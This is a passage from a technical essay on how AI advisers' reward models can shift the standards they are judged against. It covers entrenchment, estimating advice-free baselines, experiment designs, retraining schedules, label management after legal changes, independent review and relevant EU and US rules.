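Ordinary monitoring can't identify this. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) simulated streams of cases in which certain predictions attracted more cases of the same kind, as when approving one loan encourages similar people to apply. A common detector for rising error found nothing in any scenario, because the feedback didn't raise the error and sometimes lowered it. Another detector, which monitors the cases themselves, usually detected the change but couldn't determine whether the model had caused it. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) notes that most definitions of drift have a similar limitation,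 because they don't distinguish which part of the process that generates the data has changed.

A model can stay accurate while doing harm, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter predicted survival, so they don't receive it, although radiotherapy works better on such tumours. They die sooner than before, which makes the model better at distinguishing them from patients with slower-growing tumours.

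They also prove that if a model's predicted probabilities are right both before and after deployment, and nothing else has changed, then using the model has not changed outcomes. But in the broadband example, the law was also drifting for other reasons, and the model's verdict stayed nearly right even though the advice moved the standard by 0.35.

### Two measurements and four cases

To tell the cases apart, a developer needs to know whether the error has grown and whether the standard differs from the advice-free baseline.

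| | Standard matches the baseline | Advice has moved the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Error flat | The model is still sound. Keep collecting some new labels. | Entrenchment, if the standard moved towards the verdict. New labels will confirm the old scores, so people need to judge whether the new standard is a good one. |
| Error rising | Decay from outside drift. Replace the old labels and retrain. | Decay involving a performative shift. Retrain, but also consider how people will react to the new advice. |

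A case in the top right cell is entrenchment only if the advice moved the standard toward the verdict. Suppose the verdict is 0.82 and the standard was 0.75 at labelling. Without the advice, the standard would have risen to 0.82, but a backlash against the advice kept it at 0.75. The error is flat and the standard differs from the baseline, but this is not entrenchment, because the advice left the standard further from the verdict than it would otherwise have been.

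A developer should fill in the table separately for each kind of question, such as broadband and batteries.

### Estimating the advice-free baseline

The most direct method is to withhold the advice from a random group of people. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) develops this method for medical risk scores. Its main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to high-risk patients, which prevents some cases. If developers retrain the score on those patients' outcomes, the new version will underestimate the risk for similar patients, who may then not get aspirin. The paper proposes that doctors treat a random group without using the score, so that developers can train the next version on that group alone.

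Withholding the current score from more patients makes the next score more accurate, but those patients lose the benefit of the current one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the total cost need only grow in proportion to N^(2/3) for a population of size N. If the population were 1,000 times as large, the total cost would be 100 times as large and the cost per person a tenth as large. They argue that withholding a score from some patients can be more ethical than the alternatives, because those make the score less accurate for everyone.

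A tax assistant could similarly decline to advise a random 5% of users about home workplaces. Users who received the advice and ignored it would be a poor substitute for this group, since many of them probably already doubted the claim. Some of the 5% would ask another assistant instead, which would make the advice seem less influential than it is.

Service outages cut off advice to everyone at once, without any planning by the developer. They have already shown that trading changes when ChatGPT is unavailable. But an outage lasts only hours, and official guidance stays in force during that time. An outage can therefore show what people do without advice today, but not what the rules would be if the assistant had never existed.

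Developers can also ask experts to answer questions without seeing the AI's output. If another random group of experts does see it, the difference between the groups' answers shows how much the output sways them directly. Hiding the output doesn't remove its indirect influence, because even an expert who has never used the assistant has read the new guidance and seen colleagues' returns. Giving the experts only the law from before the assistant's release would exclude the new guidance, but also any changes that would have happened without the assistant. Replacing the experts with language models would be risky because the models often apply the wrong version of the law.

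Another option is to release the assistant in some countries before others. Suppose country A has had the tax assistant for two years, half of its advisers use it, and country B hasn't had it. The table shows the share of advisers who would recommend claiming for broadband. All the figures are invented.

| | At labelling | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, advisers who use the assistant | 0.75 | 0.86 | +0.11 |
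| Country A, advisers who don't | 0.75 | 0.84 | +0.09 |
| Country B | 0.73 | 0.48 | −0.25 |

If A would have followed the same trend as B, then

advice-free baseline in A = 0.75 + (0.48 − 0.73) = 0.50

The standard in A is now 0.85 and the baseline is 0.50, so the estimated performative shift is 0.35. The reward model's score of 0.82 is 0.03 below the current standard but 0.32 above the baseline, which points to entrenchment.

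If each country's figure for each date came from a separate random sample of 200 advisers, the standard error of the estimated shift would be about 0.06. The choice of countries is a bigger source of uncertainty, because a court ruling that applied only in B could have produced the same figures. The developer would need data from more countries to exclude that explanation.

### When everyone shares one rule or price

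Comparing the two groups of advisers within country A instead would have shown a difference of only 0.02, because both groups work under the guidance that the tax office issued after millions of people claimed. The advisers who don't use the assistant show what happens to people without the advice, but only after the advice has already changed that guidance.

Share prices cause the same problem. In the earlier example, the assistant's users pushed up the opening price after good news. Investors who buy at the opening without using the assistant pay the same higher price and earn the same small return. Comparing the two groups would show no effect, even though the advice has removed most of the return for both.

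Giving the assistant to only a few people has the opposite problem, because too few would follow its advice for the price or the rule to change. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) gives the example of a subsidy for college students. A small trial may show a large rise in enrolment. But if everyone received the subsidy, there would be more graduates, their wage advantage would probably shrink, and fewer people would have a reason to enrol. The paper cites research in which ignoring this effect makes the estimate wrong by a factor of about ten.

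Financial regulators have run into this problem. The American "uptick rule" restricted short selling when a share's price was falling. Regulators suspended it for some stocks in a pilot and then repealed it for all stocks in 2007. In *Potential pilot problems*, Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2020) found that short sellers became much more aggressive after the repeal even in the pilot stocks, which researchers could have treated as a control group because the rule was already suspended for them.

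The likely reason is that many traders sell a whole list of stocks short at once. This was hard to do while the rule still covered most of the list, even if some stocks were exempt. Jones (2019) summarises the problem in a set of slides: "Controls aren't actually controls." Boehmer and colleagues advise anyone designing a regulatory pilot to consider such spillovers carefully.

Withholding advice from individuals can still show how much the advice changes what people claim, but not how much the standard then changes in response to those claims.

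### Experiments that still work

To measure how a shared standard responds to advice, an experiment has to vary the advice from one standard to another, not among people who live under the same one.

A developer could randomly choose which countries or states receive the assistant first. This delays access for the others and gives a small sample, because a million users in one country still provide only one observation of its law. Differences in size reduce precision further. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026) cites a result that unequal groups multiply the variance penalty by 1 + cv², where cv is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their average. If nine countries are the same size and a tenth is eleven times as large, this factor is 3.25. When most of the variation comes from events that affect a whole country, these ten countries give about as much precision as three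 equal ones.

This design also assumes that one country's rules don't affect another's. If B's tax office copied A's guidance, the estimated effect would be too small. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Spillovers* points out that every study of spillovers needs some assumption of this kind, for example that distant places don't affect each other.

**One test is to turn the advice on and off.** Switchback experiments, which are common at large online platforms, randomly change the treatment of a whole region from one period to the next. *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that these experiments have far fewer independent units than observations. They could suit a market in which prices adjust within hours, but they would work badly for law, because guidance issued while the assistant was on would still apply after it was turned off.

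A single country has many unsettled tax questions, each with its own standard. The assistant could give its usual advice on half of them, chosen at random, and explain both sides on the rest. If the standards moved further toward the reward model's verdicts on the first half than on the second, the advice would be the likely cause. The drawback is less decisive advice on half the questions. The comparison would also be weaker if the standard for one question affected another, as when a ruling on broadband changes how the tax office treats phone bills.

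Gower-Winter and colleagues tested a related method on simulated data:

1. Divide the cases into groups and give each group a fixed prediction, whatever the model would have predicted.
2. Swap the predictions after a set number of cases.
3. Check whether the mix of incoming cases changed differently after right and wrong predictions.

The method usually detected strong feedback. When there was no feedback, it raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs. It worked on two of three real datasets to which the researchers had added artificial feedback, but failed on the third, in which only 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class. It has to run before the model reaches a stable point, because after that the mix of cases stops changing. A developer would also have to adapt it for law, because it tracks which cases arrive rather than what the right answer is.

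The main ethical problem is that some predictions have to be deliberately made wrong. This is easier to accept when a question is unsettled and has two defensible answers, because nobody yet knows which one the courts will prefer.

*Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) still randomises between individuals but assumes that they affect one another only through market prices, which balance supply and demand. Researchers then have to account for changes in a few prices instead of every interaction between traders. This approach seems less promising for tax, because no equation like the one that sets supply equal to demand predicts when a legislature will act.

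Any of these could be expensive. *The role of pilot studies in financial regulation* also lists as problems selection bias and the difficulty of keeping participants unaware of the trial. It suggests that existing data or economic theory can often answer the question instead.

### Performative power

A developer may first want to know whether its advice has enough influence to matter. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) define a measure of this. If z(u) is the current behaviour of person u, and z_f(u) is what that person would do if the firm took action f, then

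performative power = the largest value, over all actions f available to the firm, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

For example, a tax assistant could start advising against the broadband claim. The distance is 1 if this changes a user's decision and 0 if it doesn't. If 25 users in 100 would decide differently, the firm's power is at least 0.25. It could be higher, because another change to the advice might have a larger effect.

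Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm with little power over people has little to gain from steering them, so it can do almost as well by fitting its model to current data. In their model, a monopoly can have considerable power, while two competing firms with identical services have none. That result is less reassuring for AI advice, because several assistants can change a standard together, as the three tax assistants did in the earlier example.

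### An experiment on online search

*An engine not a camera* (2024), by Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, measured the performative power of search engines using a browser extension that rearranged Google and Bing results before people saw them. For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid adverts and shopping boxes. This took about 40 milliseconds, and early users gave no sign of noticing the changes.

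The extension recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people between September 2023 and January 2024. The researchers kept 45,625 of them, partly because they discarded each person's first four days, when people might have behaved differently knowing they were in a study. Nearly 99% of the clicks were on Google.

| Change on Google | Effect on clicks for the result that Google ranked first |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | Fell from 43% to 24% of clicks |
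| Moved down two places | Fell by 27 percentage points |
| Moved down one place, with adverts and shopping boxes above | Fell by 66%, compared with first place and no adverts or boxes |

The last row covers only searches for which Google normally showed a shopping box.

Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. Each ranking was therefore close to performatively stable, and its clicks would have reinforced it in a search engine that learned from them. The random swaps showed that Google's order still contained real information, because Google's top result received more clicks in first place than other results did when they were moved there.

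The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so the exact figures may not apply to everyone. The study also assumed that rearranging the results of one search didn't affect clicks on another, which is reasonable for searches but not for a shared tax rule.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimated power over a whole market by multiplying the effect on clicks by the share of traffic it applied to. They assumed that a shopping site gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those while it is in the top two results. With an average loss of 53% of clicks in those positions, Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic (0.80 × 0.70 × 0.53).

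### What a study of an AI adviser would need

A similar extension could change the order in which an assistant presents two options, or add the case against its recommendation. Larger changes to the advice would probably need the developer's cooperation. Either way, the researchers would have to show participants only answers that a qualified adviser could defend, because participants might act on them.

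The outcome would also be harder to observe. A click happens within seconds, but a tax claim may come months after the advice, and an audit years later. Researchers would need participants' permission to see their returns, whereas the search study didn't store people's queries.

They would also have to record what the assistant told each person. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that without a record of the predictions, researchers generally can't separate the predictions' effect from other influences. The advice also has to vary among people in the same circumstances. Otherwise, the data may not show whether the circumstances or the advice led to the claim.

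The first part of such a study would be fairly manageable. If about half of users claim, it would need roughly 1,600 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. If the assistant served a quarter of all taxpayers and its advice changed 25% of its users' decisions, it would change about 6% of all taxpayers' decisions.

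Measuring the effect on the standard would take much longer, and more users wouldn't help. Suppose the researchers randomised questions, and unrelated causes typically moved each question's standard by 25 percentage points in either direction. They would need about 100 unsettled questions in each half to detect an average shift of ten points with the same chance of success, and would have to follow them until courts and tax offices had time to respond.

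## How often to retrain and review a reward model

Retraining a reward model costs money, and so does leaving an outdated one in use. If the standard drifts steadily for reasons other than the model's own outputs, the best retraining interval balances the two costs.

Let C be the full cost of retraining, which includes new labels, training the reward model and the policy, and testing the result. Outdated advice costs nothing just after retraining, but the monthly loss then grows by k each month. Over an interval of T months the losses add up to kT²/2, so the average monthly cost is

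C/T + kT/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2C/k)

If C is $40,000 and k is $5,000, the best interval is four months. Retraining and outdated advice then cost $10,000 a month each.

The interval doesn't have to be exact. Retraining every two months or every eight months would cost $25,000 a month instead of $20,000. A developer who underestimates k by a factor of four would wait twice as long as is optimal between retrainings and pay 25% more.

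The age of the labels can matter more than the retraining interval. If the labels are already L months old when the developer trains on them, they add kL to the monthly loss however often the developer retrains, where k is the monthly loss added by each month of age. With k at $5,000, year-old audit results would add $60,000 a month, so a faster source of labels would save more than any change to the schedule.

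### Changes that happen on one day

A statute usually takes effect on a fixed date, so the loss from an outdated reward model jumps on that date instead of growing steadily. Suppose the legislature amends one rule a year, nothing else changes, each retraining costs $40,000, and advice based on the old rule costs $30,000 a month. A developer who retrains every four months will be two months late on average and will pay 3 × $40,000 + 2 × $30,000 = $180,000 a year. Retraining once a year, in time for the amendment, would reduce that to $40,000.

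Developers should retrain a reward model for tax questions when the law changes, rather than on a fixed schedule. Legislatures normally publish amendments before they take effect, which gives developers time to collect new labels. The old rule still applies to earlier events, so the retrained model has to reward different answers for different tax years.

Professional judgement has no effective date. A tax assistant would therefore need both a trigger for amendments and a calendar for slower drift.

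### Published methods for timing retraining

Many systems retrain when a statistical test detects a change in the data, without considering the cost of retraining. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023), by Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, introduced CARA, an algorithm that compares this cost with the loss from using a stale model. One version retrains when the estimated loss passes a threshold, another retrains when the accumulated loss does, and a third searches for the best fixed interval between retrainings.

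In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) proposed a method that uses the records of earlier models to forecast how often each current or future model would be wrong in each later period. The method then compares the total cost of retraining now with the cost of waiting. Because the forecasts are uncertain, it compares the 95th percentile of each cost, which favours the option that would cost less if things went badly.

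The table shows their results for predicting whether electricity prices would rise or fall. One retraining cost as much as getting 90% of one period's predictions wrong in the expensive case, and 10% in the cheap case. Total cost includes retraining and errors.

| Method | Expensive: retrainings | Expensive: total cost | Cheap: retrainings | Cheap: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift detector (ADWIN, 5% threshold) | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
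| CARA, fixed interval | 1.0 | 3.34 | 1.0 | 2.54 |
| CARA, threshold | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| Forecasting method | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Perfect foresight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

When retraining was expensive, the best schedule was never to retrain, even though the data had drifted. The shift detector retrained equally often whether retraining was expensive or not, because it did not account for cost. The forecasting method had the lowest overall cost on six of the seven datasets, though sometimes by a tiny margin. CARA did slightly better on the seventh, flight delays.

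Regol and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile over T periods:

number of retrainings ≤ T − √(α/L)

Here α is the cost of retraining relative to the cost of errors, and L is the most that one extra period of freshness can reduce the error rate. In the $40,000 example, α/L is 40,000/5,000 = 8. Over three months the limit is 0.17, so the developer shouldn't retrain at all. Over a year the limit is 9.2, which is much less helpful because the simple formula suggests retraining three times.

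These methods would be hard to use for tax advice. The main experiments started with records from about seven earlier periods, and an assistant that gets labels once a year would need about seven years to collect as many. The methods also assume that drift doesn't depend on which model is in use.

### When retraining moves the target

Under performative shift, retraining changes the outcomes that the next model must predict. In the deduction model with a = −1.2, each change in the prediction moves the true acceptance rate 1.2 times as far in the opposite direction. With full updates, the prediction therefore cycles between 0.30 and 0, and retraining more often would only speed up the cycle.

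A developer can avoid this by moving only part of the way to the new fit. If η is the fraction moved, then

new prediction = old prediction + η × (latest acceptance rate − old prediction)

and each round multiplies the remaining gap to the stable prediction by

1 − η(1 − a)

A full update has η = 1, which gives −1.2, so the gap grows. Moving halfway gives 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so each round removes 90% of the gap. Starting from 0.30, the predictions go to 0.15, 0.135 and 0.1365, very close to the stable value of 0.1364. (The first step removes slightly more than 90% because the acceptance rate can't fall below zero.)

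Retraining would converge with any fraction below 2/(1 − a), or about 0.91 here. The general convergence theorem doesn't guarantee this, because sensitivity measures how strongly people respond but not in which direction.

Partial updates can stop oscillation, but they are less useful when predictions reinforce themselves. With a = 0.5, moving halfway removes only a quarter of the gap each round, while a full update removes half. With a = 1.2, partial updates slow the prediction's climb to 1 but don't prevent this entrenchment.

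Training by small gradient steps is another kind of partial update. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that it converges under the same limit on sensitivity as full retraining, though more slowly. Below that limit, the direction that reduces error on today's data is less than 90 degrees from the direction that would reduce it on the stable model's data, so each sufficiently small step makes some progress.

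The simplest partial update to a reward model is probably to average the old and new scores, but this does not move the resulting advice halfway. Suppose the score gap in favour of claiming falls from 1.5 to 0. With β = 0.5 and a starting policy that advises claiming with 50% probability, a full update would reduce the share of users advised to claim from 95% to 50%. Averaging the scores gives a gap of 0.75 and a share of 82%.

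A partial update is also the wrong response to an amendment. If the legislature excludes home batteries, the correct gap changes from 1.5 to −1.5, and averaging the two gives zero. The assistant would then tell half its users to claim a deduction that no longer exists.

### Deploying every update or waiting

A developer can also update a model privately several times before releasing it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare two strategies. "Greedy deploy" releases the model after every new data point, while "lazy deploy" collects a growing batch of data between releases. If the batch before release k is proportional to k^α, then reaching an average squared distance of δ from the stable model takes roughly:

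| | Releases | Data points |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1/δ | 1/δ |
| Lazy | 1/δ^(1/α) | 1/δ^((1+α)/α) |

(The survey prints the exponent for lazy releases as α, but only 1/α fits its figure for data points.)

With α = 2, lazy deploy requires 10 times as many releases and 1,000 times as much data to reduce the squared distance by a factor of 100. Greedy deploy requires 100 times as much of both. Greedy deploy works well when the performative effect is weak, and lazy deploy converges faster when the effect is stronger.

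As with full retraining, neither guarantee covers a reward model built on a neural network, but the trade-off is still relevant. Each release of a tax assistant needs testing and may change what people claim, which is a reason to collect more labels before each release. But expert labels are expensive, and the law may change while the developer collects them.

### Environments that respond slowly

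The basic theory assumes that people respond fully to each model before the developer collects new data. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this environment as having no memory, so it reacts to each model as if it were the first. Khorsandi and colleagues describe work by Brown and others that drops this assumption and lets the data depend on both the current model and the population's previous state. Retraining still converges if the dependence on both is smooth and weak enough.

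When a domain responds slowly, a developer who measures the response too early can underestimate it. Suppose the tax office's acceptance rate moves a fifth of the remaining distance to its final value each month. With a = 0.5, a prediction of 0.30 will eventually raise the rate from 0.30 to 0.45, but after one month the rate is only 0.33. A developer who retrained then would estimate the effect of the advice as 0.03 instead of 0.15, a fifth of its true size.

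Sometimes, though, it is better to retrain sooner. With a = −1.2, retraining before the office has fully responded works like a partial update, because the new data reflect only part of the reaction. In this example, the predictions converge at any retraining interval up to ten months. At intervals of eleven months or more, the office has responded almost fully before each retraining, and the predictions cycle.

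Institutions may also do nothing for a long time and then act suddenly. If a tax office takes two years to respond and then rejects every claim, a developer who retrains every four months will see no reaction at five retrainings in a row. Markets can be slow too. Returns on published trading signals, for example, declined gradually.

A developer can measure outcomes every month but retrain less often. If the monthly figures are still moving in one direction, the developer knows that the latest labels don't yet show the domain's full response to the model's outputs.

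### What to do with old labels after a rule change

A rule change rarely makes every old label useless. The following treatment is a proposal, based on the evidence about ageing legal labels:

| Effect of the change on the label | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only the wording of the law changed | Keep | A divorce question after "the man and the woman" became "each spouse" |
| The label is still right for earlier events | Re-date, by adding the period to the question | A battery claim for the year before the exclusion |
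| The preference may be different for later events | Relabel, by asking raters to compare the same answers under the new text | The same battery claim for the following year |
| Nobody can tell which version of the law the rater applied | Discard from training | "Can I deduct a battery?", with no date |

Some labels need two treatments, as when a developer could both re-date the old battery label and collect a new one for later years. The two labels would then no longer contradict each other, which would solve the main problem with pooling labels from before and after an amendment.

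This works only if the reward model uses dates when scoring answers, and language models often fail to use what they have learned about when a law applied. Before release, the developer should test the reward model on pairs of questions that differ only in the date and check that its preferred answer changes when the law does.

The developer can find the affected labels much more easily if it has recorded which provisions each one relies on. Other useful details to record are the date of the events, the version of the law, the rater's reasons and whether the rater had seen the assistant's advice. A qualified person still has to read each amendment to decide whether the answer has changed.

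Labels from before the assistant's release are worth archiving even when they are too old for training, because reviewers may need them later to estimate the baseline without the assistant's advice.

Market labels need different treatment, since nobody can relabel a past return. A developer can only give older returns less weight or drop them, and dropping too many leaves too little data to train on.

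### Giving the grader the current law

If the reward model is a prompted language model, adding the new rule to its prompt may be enough to update it. This works for questions whose answers follow from a written text, provided that the model applies the text it receives and the register of amendments is complete. Unsettled questions still need new ratings from qualified advisers.

If updating the prompt and checking the result costs $400 instead of $40,000, the formula for steady drift gives an interval of 12 days instead of four months. A simple way to test whether the grader follows the updated prompt is to have it score the same answers under the old and new prompts. If the rule has changed but the scores haven't, the grader is probably relying on what it learned in training.

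Even after the developer updates the grader, an assistant trained on the old scores will keep giving the old advice until the developer retrains it or gives it the current law too. Giving it the current law is faster and could protect users while the developer prepares a full retraining.

### Review on a separate schedule

Frequent retraining can hide entrenchment. In the broadband example, professional support for claiming rose from 0.75 to 0.85 in two years because people followed the advice. A developer who retrained every four months would see support rise by an average of less than 0.02 each time. An alarm set to detect a change of 0.05 between retrainings would never go off, and the model would seem accurate against each new set of labels.

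Retraining keeps the reward model close to the current standard. A review checks whether the advice has changed that standard and whether the change is acceptable, so it needs three things that a retraining schedule doesn't provide.

The interval between reviews should depend on how quickly people and institutions respond to the model's outputs, rather than on how quickly labels age. A tax assistant's reward model could be reviewed every year, early enough to change the advice before people file their returns. Each review should compare the standard with its level at launch as well as at the previous review, so that a series of small changes doesn't go unnoticed.

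The reviewers should get independent labels from experts who have not seen the assistant's answers and whose pay doesn't depend on agreeing with it. The training team should not select these experts or train them with examples that the current reward model scored highly. The assistant's advice may still have changed the experts' profession, so the reviewers also need an estimate of the advice-free baseline before they can use the diagnostic table.

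Retraining can't correct entrenchment, so reviewers also need the power to change or stop deployment. They could withdraw the assistant's recommendation on one question, have the assistant explain both sides, or suspend the whole product.

Reviewing every question would be too expensive. When about three quarters of advisers favour claiming, detecting a difference of ten percentage points between two groups takes roughly 300 advisers in each. The reviewers should therefore start with unsettled questions on which the assistant gives many people the same advice and large sums are at stake.

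### Proposed triggers for law, finance and tax

The triggers below are proposals, and their thresholds are starting points for discussion, not research findings.

| Domain | Retrain when | Review, and pause the advice if necessary, when |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A new statute or a ruling by a top court changes the answer to at least 1% of users' questions | Over 90% of answers to an unsettled question favour one side, or a court adopts a reading that the assistant has promoted |
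| Finance | The return that users can still earn after costs has halved since labelling, or trading rules change | Users account for over 5% of trading in a share, or most of them trade in the same direction |
| Tax | An amendment or official guidance changes an answer, or disagreement with fresh ratings rises by five percentage points | Claims for one deduction double in a year, or the authority announces an investigation into them |

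An amendment should trigger retraining before it takes effect, but most other changes become visible only after they happen. Some changes call for both retraining and review. For example, if a tax office issues guidance accepting broadband claims, the developer should update the labels, and the reviewers should ask whether the assistant's advice led to the guidance.

Returns are too noisy to serve as a simple monthly trigger for retraining. A strategy with normally distributed returns and a constant annual Sharpe ratio of 3, which is very high, will still do worse than a safe investment in about one month in five. A developer who retrained after every bad month would mostly be reacting to chance. A better measure may be how much of a price move happens before users can trade, because it shows more directly whether other investors are acting on the same information.

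The tax trigger based on claims also needs a comparison. Claims might double because more people started working from home. A similar rise in a country without the assistant would suggest an outside cause.

### What regulators require

The main rules that apply to retraining and monitoring cover only some AI advisers:

| Rule | Who it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(4), on feedback loops | High-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release | Applies from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
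| EU AI Act, Article 72, on monitoring after release | Providers of high-risk AI systems | In application since 2 August 2026, but with unclear effect until the high-risk rules apply |
| US guidance on model risk | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets, and not generative or agentic AI | In effect since April 2026, but not enforceable |

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable safeguards. This could apply to a reward model that learns from ratings shaped by its own policy's advice. But the article doesn't mention systems that change the law or prices used to judge them, and it is unclear whether periodic retraining counts as continuing to learn.

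The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. The listed high-risk uses include employment, education, access to essential services and the administration of justice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The list would normally cover a system that helps judges interpret the law or one that assesses people's credit. Tax and investment advice for consumers are not listed, so an assistant that offers only these would probably fall outside both articles.

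Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Where relevant, they must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could matter when several assistants influence the same standard. The Omnibus requires the European Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 72 itself. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists it as applicable since 2 August 2026 to high-risk systems in certain regulated products. However, the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor compliance with don't apply until 2027 or 2028, so it is hard to see what the article requires in practice before then.

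Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, explains this exemption in a recital that doesn't mention retraining. A developer who retrains every four months could therefore find it hard to tell whether the exemption still holds.

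In 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. These US bank regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

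The guidance sets no fixed interval for monitoring. The right frequency depends on the type of model, its importance to the bank and when new data become available. The guidance covers conventional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so a bank has to choose its own controls for a chat assistant that gives financial advice. A reward model may be built on a language model but produces a score instead of text, so it is less clear whether it counts as generative AI.

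One recommended check compares a model's outputs with real outcomes, but an entrenched model could pass it easily. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", in which independent experts examine a model critically and have enough influence to get it changed. This is closer to the review proposed here.
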